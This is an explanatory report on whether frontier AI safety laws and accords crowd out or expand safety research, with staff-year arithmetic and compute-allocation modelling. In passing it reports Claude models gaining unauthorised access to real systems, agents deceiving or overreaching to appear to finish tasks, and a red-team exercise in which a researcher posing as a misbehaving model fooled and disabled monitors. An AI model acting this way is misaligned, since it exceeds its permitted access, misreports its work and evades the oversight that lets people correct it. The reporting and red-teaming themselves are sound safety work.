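# Whether Regulatory Compliance Work Displaces or Expands AI Safety Research at Frontier Companies

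## Safety research, compliance work and the laws that require it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Until 2025 most of their safety work was voluntary. Since then the European Union and three US states have made parts of it a legal duty, and in September 2026 six companies signed a further accord at the White House. Staff at each company now have to write the documents, meet the deadlines and deal with the auditors. It is an open question whether that work takes people and money away from AI safety research or brings more of both to it.

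### What safety researchers do

Safety research produces new knowledge or methods for making AI systems safe. At a frontier developer it falls roughly into four areas, though the same people often work in several. Alignment researchers try to build models that do what their developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn why it gives the answers it does. Evaluation teams build tests of what a model can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and of how it tends to behave. Safeguards teams work on the filters, monitoring and access limits that reduce harm when a model misbehaves or a user has bad intentions.

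An interpretability team might try to detect when a model is lying by looking at its internal state instead of its words. The team instructs the model to answer some questions honestly and others falsely, records its activations (the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it), and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier may score very well and still be useless, because it may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. So the team also tests it on cases in which the model had a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so. After weeks of work, the team may have a method that other teams can use, or it may find that the method fails outside the conditions of the experiment. Either result counts as substantive safety research because it teaches people something new about AI systems.

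### What compliance work is

Compliance work is what a company does because a law, a binding code or a formal accord requires it. One example comes from California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which the legislative database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. An employee has to find that quarter's assessments, get the results from the people who ran them, and summarize them. Lawyers will want to check the draft, since a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation. Somebody then submits the summary through a confidential channel. This process gives the state new information, but in most cases the company learns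 nothing new from it.

Unlike the summary, the assessment behind it can involve research. If the legal duty prompts a company to invent a better way of testing whether a model could evade internal monitoring, that work is both compliance and research. The boundary between the two is hard to draw in practice. SB 53 doesn't specify how deep these assessments must go, so their depth depends largely on the company's own published safety framework, which the law requires the company to follow.

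Writing that framework is probably the largest single drafting job. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, released a public-domain template for the European version, so developers need not start from scratch. Its headings include risk identification, risk acceptance, estimated timelines to higher risk tiers, mitigation effectiveness, qualified evaluation teams and monitoring after release. A lawyer can fill in some of these alone, but the section on whether mitigations work requires time from the researchers who study them.

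### The three state laws

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or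 by evading the control of its developer or user.

All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against risk staff who report a substantial danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations they apply, how they protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they manage the risks of internal use. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and give monthly updates to whoever raised them.

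Much of this work is not new. The California legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and a company can include the transparency report in the system card, the technical document usually published alongside a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues similarly that the state bills that became law were generally modest ones that mirrored industry practice, while more demanding bills failed. This matters because only the work that a law adds can displace or expand safety research.

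SB 53 mostly adds reporting requirements, some of which need expert judgement. One type of reportable incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An alignment researcher will likely have to decide whether a strange log entry meets that description, and the time limit for reporting will already be running.

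New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of the office that oversees them.

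Lawyers disagree on whether California and New York require the same frameworks. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' requirements identical. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for laboratory staff, describes New York's as more detailed. The two laws list the topics in almost the same words, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's new office can write rules, which may or may not give this difference in wording a practical effect.

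Sources disagree more consequentially about whether New York requires an independent audit. *From Transparency to Oversight*, an alert on the legal news site JD Supra, lists audits among the Act's obligations and says the Act takes effect in July 2027. The amended statute does not require audits and takes effect in January. It requires only that the framework describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and that the transparency report summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The confusion is understandable because the bill as introduced would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, as *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, from the policy-tracking firm MultiState, explains. Opponents got that provision removed before the bill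 was signed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), also repeats details from earlier versions, attributing to New York a $100 million compute-cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties that are not in the amended text.

Illinois does require an audit, under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Where California and New York differed, its drafters generally took the stricter option, such as California's whistleblower protections and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The disclosure statement and whistleblower duties apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028, according to lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois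 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They also argue that the three similar laws amount to a national standard in practice, which suggests that a developer can reuse much of one state's paperwork in another.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party with technical expertise in frontier model safety to audit it every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the law's framework provisions, explains any deviations, recommends improvements and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a summary. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The audit checks whether a company followed its own written framework and need not involve testing a model. On its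 face, it is compliance work with little research in it, though the people qualified to do it may be researchers.

### Europe

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Its safety requirements for these models apply to any company that used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, to train a model offered in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. According to the European Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information.

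Signatories assess risks from weapons capabilities, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They report serious incidents within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must include a root cause analysis, which is routine engineering when the cause is a misconfigured server but could become an interpretability project when a model does something nobody expected.

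The Code also contains the clearest instruction in any of these regimes to fund the kind of people who do safety research. Evaluation teams should have adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access to a model before release. Companies must resource their risk management teams appropriately and bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

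Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, at first without the threat of enforcement. Kodama and Chen reported in January 2026 that the European Commission was to begin enforcing it in August 2026. By December, the Commission should therefore be able to enforce the evaluation and security standards, though four months is a short time to judge how strictly it intends to do so.

### Washington

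No federal statute of this kind exists, and the Trump administration has tried to override the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. That December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt "cumbersome" ones. Congress has not done so, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as still at an impasse on 30 September 2026. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Pre-emption might not reduce compliance work, however. One bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would require large developers to hire federally licensed organisations to audit them.

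In the meantime the administration has relied on promises. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to which the other three report. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

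The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by that date, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

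Work under a voluntary accord can be counted as compliance work because it takes up researchers' time just as legally required work does. A company that has promised the White House an auditor by 31 December will have people working on it that month. The accord's two deadlines also fall shortly before and after 1 January, when New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect.

| Regime | Whom it binds | Start | Incident reports | Outside check |
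|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Optional; developer discloses its extent |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Optional; developer discloses its extent |
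| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models at or above 10^25 operations in the EU | August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Independent evaluators for new models, with an exception |
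| White House accord | Six signatories | Signed 29 September 2026; deadlines 31 December and 31 January | None among the four commitments | External auditor |

### Two rival claims

One view is that compliance work displaces safety research. Few people can judge whether a model deceived its overseers or whether a safeguard works, and companies ask those same people to draft frameworks, classify incidents and answer auditors. Unless the safety budget grows to match, the hours they spend on compliance are taken from research. Managers may also start to treat a clean audit as the goal and lose interest in questions that no regulator asks. The argument holds only if the budget is more or less fixed and compliance work needs researchers. Lawyers and project managers might be able to do it instead.

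The opposite view is that compliance work expands safety research. A commercial developer under pressure to ship has reasons to underspend on safety, and a legal duty backed by penalties gives its safety team a new claim on money and staff. Rules that oblige a company to measure dangerous capabilities, which nobody yet measures very well, create demand for better methods. Disclosure may also help. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks, some of which outside researchers could use. The argument holds only if the new money reaches people doing research and the company would not have spent it anyway.

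Few studies have measured whether compliance work displaces or expands safety research at AI companies. The oldest of the state laws has been in force for eleven months, and developers do not usually publish how many hours their researchers spend on compliance.

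## What crowding out and crowding in mean, with a worked example

Compliance work crowds out safety research when it reduces the amount of substantive safety research that gets done, and crowds it in when it increases that amount. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. Suppose a company had 150 safety researchers before California's law took effect and has 200 now. The law could still have crowded out safety research if the company would otherwise have hired 70 more researchers instead of 50. Frontier developers have grown so fast that a rise in safety staff after a new law is by itself very weak evidence of the law's effect.

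### The accounting

Let B be the number of staff-years (one person working for one year) that a company would put into safety research without the rule, and let C be the staff-years of compliance work that the rule adds. The company may respond by hiring. If it adds b safety staff for every staff-year of compliance, it ends up with B + bC people on safety. Compliance takes C of them, which leaves B + bC − C doing nothing but research. Some compliance work is joint work, however, meaning that it meets a legal duty and also counts as substantive safety research. If r is the share of compliance that is joint, rC staff-years go back into the total:

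Research = B + bC − C + rC = B + (b + r − 1)C

Each staff-year of compliance takes one staff-year from research and adds back b staff-years through hiring and r through joint work. Research therefore grows when b + r exceeds 1. With a fixed budget and no joint work, b and r are both zero and research falls by C. b could also exceed 1 if a company's safety team used the law to win more posts than compliance required. The size of b in practice depends on how companies set their safety budgets, which is an empirical question.

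In this example, a company has 200 safety staff (B) and must do 40 staff-years of compliance work (C), 30% of which also counts as research (r). The numbers are illustrative because developers do not publish real ones. If the company hires enough people to cover half of the compliance work (b = 0.5), it adds 20 staff, for a total of 220. Compliance takes up 40 staff-years, but 12 of those also count as research, so research comes to 180 + 12 = 192, a loss of 8. If b is 0.9, the company adds 36 staff and research comes to 196 + 12 = 208, a gain of 8. The law and the duties are the same in both cases, and research stays at 200 when b is 0.7.

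| | No rule | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 200 | 220 | 236 |
| Staff-years on compliance alone | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Research staff-years | 200 | 192 | 208 |
| Research as a share of safety staff | 100% | 87% | 88% |
| Change for the company | | −8 | +8 |
| Change for the field, if 40% of hires leave safety research elsewhere | | −16 | −6.4 |

C includes only the work that the rule adds. If this company would have spent 25 of the 40 staff-years on its framework and system cards anyway, C is 15, and with b at 0.5 the loss is 3 staff-years instead of 8. Critics and supporters of a law can both exaggerate its effect by counting every hour spent on a legally required document.

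The share of safety staff doing research falls to almost the same figure in both cases. It falls whenever some compliance work is not joint work, because people who do only compliance now count as safety staff. A survey showing that safety teams spend an eighth of their time on paperwork would therefore be equally consistent with the company that lost research and the one that gained it. People who complain about paperwork are usually talking about this share, but the effect on AI safety depends more on the total amount of research.

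The company's gain can also come at the expense of safety research elsewhere. When b is 0.9, the company hires 36 people. If 40 percent of them leave safety research at a university, a nonprofit or another developer, those employers lose 14.4 staff-years. The company gains 8, so the field loses 6.4 overall. The field has a net loss whenever more than about 22 percent of the hires come from safety research elsewhere. This assumes that the old employers leave the posts empty. If they train newcomers to fill them, the loss shrinks over time. Where compliance hires come from is another empirical question.

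Timing can also reverse the result. Hiring researchers takes months, while a legal deadline arrives on a fixed date. Suppose b is only 0.2 in the first year and 0.9 after that. Research drops to 180 in the first year and then runs at 208, so the company needs another two and a half years to make up the loss. C will probably fall too, since revising a framework is less work than writing one. But a company might instead hire generously in the year a law takes effect, then let its safety budget return to what it would have been without the law, even though the legal duties remain. A study of the first year alone could therefore overstate or understate crowding out.

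Counting staff-years also treats researchers as interchangeable. Suppose the people who move to compliance are experienced, and each new hire produces three quarters as much research in the first years. The 36 hires are then worth 27 experienced researchers, and the company that seemed to gain 8 staff-years has lost 1. Compliance work could instead raise the quality of research, if a regulator's question leads good researchers to an important problem the company had neglected. There is no agreed measure of research quality, so most studies of crowding out in other industries count money, people, patents or products.

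### Joint work and its hard cases

The value of r depends more on judgement than the other quantities in the formula do, because someone has to decide what counts as research. The motive for the work doesn't matter. A new method is research even if a lawyer asked for it, while a project that a researcher chose freely is not research if nobody learns anything from it. Most legally required tasks mix research with other work, so it makes more sense to classify the hours spent on them than the documents they produce.

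A company might run a dangerous-capability test because a law sets a deadline. METR (2026) did similar work, though not under a statute, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June before the model's release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to give a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper bound. Doing so by testing alone would have required developing more hard tasks. Running the 38 tasks produced facts about one model, which matter a great deal to whoever decides on its release but teach other researchers fairly little. Building harder tasks would count as research because other teams could use them on later models. A company with three weeks until its deadline will usually run the tasks it has instead of building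 harder ones.

The stricter reading of "new knowledge" is more useful because it depends on whether people have learned something about how models behave, fail or can be made safer, beyond the fact that a particular model passed. A broader reading, which counts any new measurement of a new model, is also defensible, and it changes the answer. Suppose it raises r from 0.3 to 0.6 for the company that hires 0.5 people per unit of compliance. Research is then 204 instead of 192, and crowding out becomes crowding in, although nobody has done anything differently.

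On that reading, rerunning an old benchmark is almost never research. An employee runs the same questions on a new model and copies the score into a transparency report. Once models score near the maximum, the result cannot distinguish a strong model from a slightly weaker one. A team learns something the first time a rerun shows that the test no longer distinguishes models, but later reruns only repeat that finding. A long series of scores can also reveal a trend, and in that case most of the value comes from the analysis.

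An incident database is harder to classify. Entering a date, a model name and a severity level is clerical work, but finding out what happened may not be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's staff found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident in August while assembling material to share with METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Counting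 the incidents was mostly record-keeping on a huge scale. Studying why the models acted as they did is alignment research, and staff had a fourth case to study because they were preparing records for an outsider.

Incident records can be useful to others even when the company that keeps them learns little from them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR collected incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and cheating in its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent overstepped its instructions and how much it tried to hide. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. No single company's records could have supported a comparison across four developers. The hours a company spends filing such reports may therefore contribute to the field's research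 even if they add nothing to the company's own.

### When a risk report adds knowledge

In a risk report, a developer argues, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic writes these reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so they are not strictly compliance work, but they are a good model of what a demanding law might require. The misalignment section rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

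The most useful check on that section came in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three METR reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

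If that is right, much of the misalignment section did little to support its conclusion, because capability tests had already supplied the most important evidence. Anthropic's February report is a similar example of how a document can reach a true conclusion without telling its readers anything new. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and accepted the conclusion, but found the evidence there inadequate to establish it and relied on evidence from elsewhere.

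The October reviewers did, however, learn from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's own staff presumably already knew about those examples, so writing them down disclosed existing knowledge without adding to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had been sceptical of such reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a good deal of the August report was new to him. Disclosure is valuable and may lead to research elsewhere, but the hours spent on it should not count towards r.

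Experiments that feed a report should count as safety research. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The exercise also showed that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, a finding other developers can use when building their own monitors. Criticism of a report can also prompt new work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) led to recommendations for incident tracking, more tests and data filtering.

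The October review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the reasoning better than the facts. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a companion review in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

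METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative for that kind of judgement, to avoid helping other developers move faster. New knowledge that stays inside one company counts towards that company's research but does much less for the field.

A company could estimate r by logging hours by activity. Suppose a report takes ten staff-years, with two spent on attacking the monitors, one on a new alignment test, and seven on drafting, legal review and redaction. Then r is 0.3. If the company would have attacked its monitors anyway, those two staff-years belong in B, and r for the remaining eight is about 0.13.

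### Difference-in-differences

Since nobody can observe the counterfactual, researchers estimate it from firms that a rule does not cover. The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a law covers one group of developers, whose safety research staff grow from an average of 100 to 130. In a similar group outside the law, the average grows from 100 to 140. The estimated effect of the law is the first change minus the second:

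(130 − 100) − (140 − 100) = −10

Research grew at the regulated firms, yet the estimate is that each has ten fewer researchers than it would have had without the law. This estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Analysts cannot test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together for several years beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more believable.

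Smaller firms are hard to use as a comparison group. Suppose the unregulated group started at 50 researchers and grew to 70. Subtracting its growth from that of the large firms now gives 30 − 20, a gain of ten. But the small firms grew by 40 percent, and if the large firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate, they would have reached 140, so the effect is again a loss of ten. With the same data, the sign of the effect depends on whether one expects the two groups to grow by equal numbers or equal percentages.

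The best comparisons come from natural experiments, in which a threshold or start date splits similar firms into regulated and unregulated groups. A developer with revenue of $480 million probably resembles one with $520 million, but only the larger has the heavier duties under California's law. Few frontier developers are near that threshold, though, and the largest all came under the law on the same day. Companies also prepare early. For example, California's governor signed the law three months before it took effect, so a study that used December 2025 as its baseline would miss any hiring the law prompted that autumn.

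Staff moving between the groups is also a problem. In the worked example with b at 0.9, the regulated company gained 8 staff-years of research and other employers lost 14.4. If those employers were the comparison group, difference-in-differences would give an apparent gain of 8 − (−14.4) = 22.4 staff-years, although the field as a whole lost 6.4.

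## Are safety budgets fixed, or do they grow with legal duties?

The effect of a law on research depends heavily on b, the number of extra safety staff a company hires for each staff-year of compliance. People who expect crowding out usually assume that b is close to zero. They reason that a company gives safety a fixed allocation of money, staff and computing power, and doesn't replace what compliance work uses. If so, every hour a researcher spends on a legally required document is an hour lost to research. None of these assumptions is certain, but they are more convincing for computing power than for money.

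### Does safety have a set allocation?

OpenAI promised an allocation of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute (computing power) it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. Because the pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had on one date, it would have shrunk quickly as a share of the total. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, 20 percent of its current compute is 1.25 percent of what it will have in two years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get compute, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised share.

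Compliance work cannot explain the shortfall, because no law on frontier AI applied yet. A safety budget can evidently shrink without regulation, so a law that only keeps safety spending level may still have prevented a fall.

Anthropic has a looser arrangement, judging by the registration statement it filed in October 2026, a disclosure US law requires before a public share sale. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), draws on it at length. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use, and it plans the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic has separately put safety's share of its research compute at roughly 6 percent, but that figure covers one week and rests on approximate labelling.

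Anthropic therefore seems to have no fixed share of compute for safety that compliance work would use up. It also seems to have no protected share, so a safety team that needs chips for a mandatory test has to compete with other teams for them. Anthropic would find it hard to add compute quickly, because it buys most of it under multi-year commitments and demand has historically exceeded supply. A company can hire another lawyer by spending slightly more, but compute for a new test has to come from some other use, at least for several months.

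### Where extra safety compute comes from

Gan models which use of compute a developer should cut when another needs more. In the model, a single developer goes through an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. Gan assumes that the developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research (making models more powerful), 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Safety therefore gets 9 percent of research compute. Anthropic estimated 6 percent for itself, so Gan's assumption is probably a little generous.

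In Gan's model, total compute is fixed, so extra safety compute must come from customers or from capability research. A regulator chooses the split that minimises the probability of humans losing control of AI, subject to a cap on the services customers give up and a limit on delay. Customers' benefit rises with the square root of the compute serving them, so small cuts reduce it only slightly. If their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they keep about 88 percent of the benefit. The safety share nearly triples, to 14.8 percent, but safety researchers learn only about 36 percent faster. This is because Gan assumes that half of what they learn needs no dedicated compute, since some of it comes from studying models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns.

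In the main scenario, this change cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using most of the extra compute early cuts it to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the remaining danger. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If the starting probability is 25 percent, using most of the extra compute early cuts it to 14 percent.

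Whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or capability research depends on how many of capability research's chips customers could use as soon as development finishes. Slowing capability research makes customers wait longer for those chips. If customers could use all of them immediately, the extra safety compute should come from customers' share. If they could use none, it should come from capability research. In that case, the best constant split is 40.7 percent capability research, 14.3 percent safety and 45 percent customers, which delays development by a little over a month. The two options are equally good if customers' share of compute is 63.5 percent after development finishes.

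The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. When that share exceeds about 64 percent, a small cut causes little delay, and extra safety compute should come from capability research regardless of how much compute customers can use. In 2025, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. By the first half of 2026, that maximum had fallen to 27 percent, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from slowing capability work. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64 percent.

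Gan's formulas can be used to roughly estimate the effects of compliance, which Gan does not model. Suppose mandatory testing takes one percentage point of a company's compute. If the point comes from the safety share, researchers learn roughly 5 percent more slowly. If it comes from the compute serving customers, customers lose about 1 percent of their benefit. If it comes from capability research, the 18-month period lasts about three days longer.

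A company might take the compute for mandatory tests from its safety team. A regulator worried about catastrophe would be unlikely to make that choice, because it weighs the costs differently. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab", and Gan infers from the unmet demand that it values a unit of research compute above the revenue the same unit would earn from customers. A company with those priorities will protect capability research, and it already has customers waiting, so the safety team's compute is the easiest to take unless someone senior defends it. How much this matters depends on how much compute the tests use, which developers do not publish.

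### Who pays, and who replaces the work

Money for compliance need not come out of the safety budget. In the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), legal scholars describe companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI as having whole compliance teams, often with hundreds of lawyers. Frazier says the cost of a new rule is close to negligible as a share of revenue for companies of that size, but also points out that people filling in forms could be doing something more productive.

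Even if a legal department pays for compliance, the work still takes researchers' time. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), an AI governance nonprofit's costing of the European Parliament's draft rules, gives a rough estimate of how much. For each new model, it adds five people to run extra internal evaluations, of whom three are operations and legal officers and two are research scientists or professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The two specialists earn more than the other three combined, but their pay is only about a quarter of the total compliance cost for a model trained with 10^26 operations, which also includes outside evaluators, documentation and a quality management system.

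A company could charge the other three quarters to its general budget and leave the safety team's money alone. The two specialists would still lose several months each. Whether the company can replace them depends on how many such people it can hire.

A company might replace some compliance work with software. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. In a podcast, they mention compiling information about how a model was trained, running automated evaluations, and monitoring and reporting incidents. Compliance would be much harder to automate if a rule required human red-teaming or a six-month wait. They propose that some duties take effect only when cheap tools for meeting them exist.

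If they are right, compliance work will shrink over time, and expert testing, the part closest to research, will make up more of what remains. Rozenshtein objects that companies might train their models to satisfy only the letter of a rule that a machine checks. Frazier replies that automation gives companies no new incentive to game the rule. This reply is more convincing for a startup filing routine reports than for a frontier developer whose launch depends on an evaluation. Automated evaluations also use compute, so they would move part of the burden from the staff budget, which can grow fairly quickly, to the compute budget.

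### How much work the laws add

If the laws add little work, it hardly matters which budget covers it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies SB 53 covers are "basically already doing these things". Alex Bores, the assemblymember who wrote New York's RAISE Act, said much the same of an earlier version of that law.

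This weakens both sides' claims. Suppose a law adds five staff-years of compliance work at a company with 200 safety staff, and 30 percent of that work is also research. If the company hires for half of the added work, it loses a net one staff-year of research. If it hires for all of it, it gains one and a half. Neither change would be visible in a company that is growing quickly. However, Ji's remark describes what companies do now, and OpenAI's pledge shows that voluntary practices can lapse. Bores also said that the Act would ensure that no company had an incentive to "abandon its safety plan", and the law may have most of its effect in years when a company would otherwise have cut back.

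The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) that the European Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called SB 53's burdens excessive, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The firm invests in startups, most of which fall well below the law's thresholds. By contrast, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance costs under laws with such thresholds to be a small fraction of development spending, because a company that can afford the compute can usually afford the scrutiny.

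Few people have published figures, and their methods are rough. In the American Enterprise Institute op-ed *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year (roughly half to one and a half full-time jobs) and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The estimates are based on an earlier version of the bill that required regular third-party audits, which the final law does not.

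Rinehart had tried the method before in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, where chatbots played compliance officers at companies subject to privacy and export-control rules. Their estimates were often close to the official ones, but higher for continuing costs. The official figures were also forecasts, so the comparison cannot show that the chatbots were right about real workloads. Rinehart calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable".

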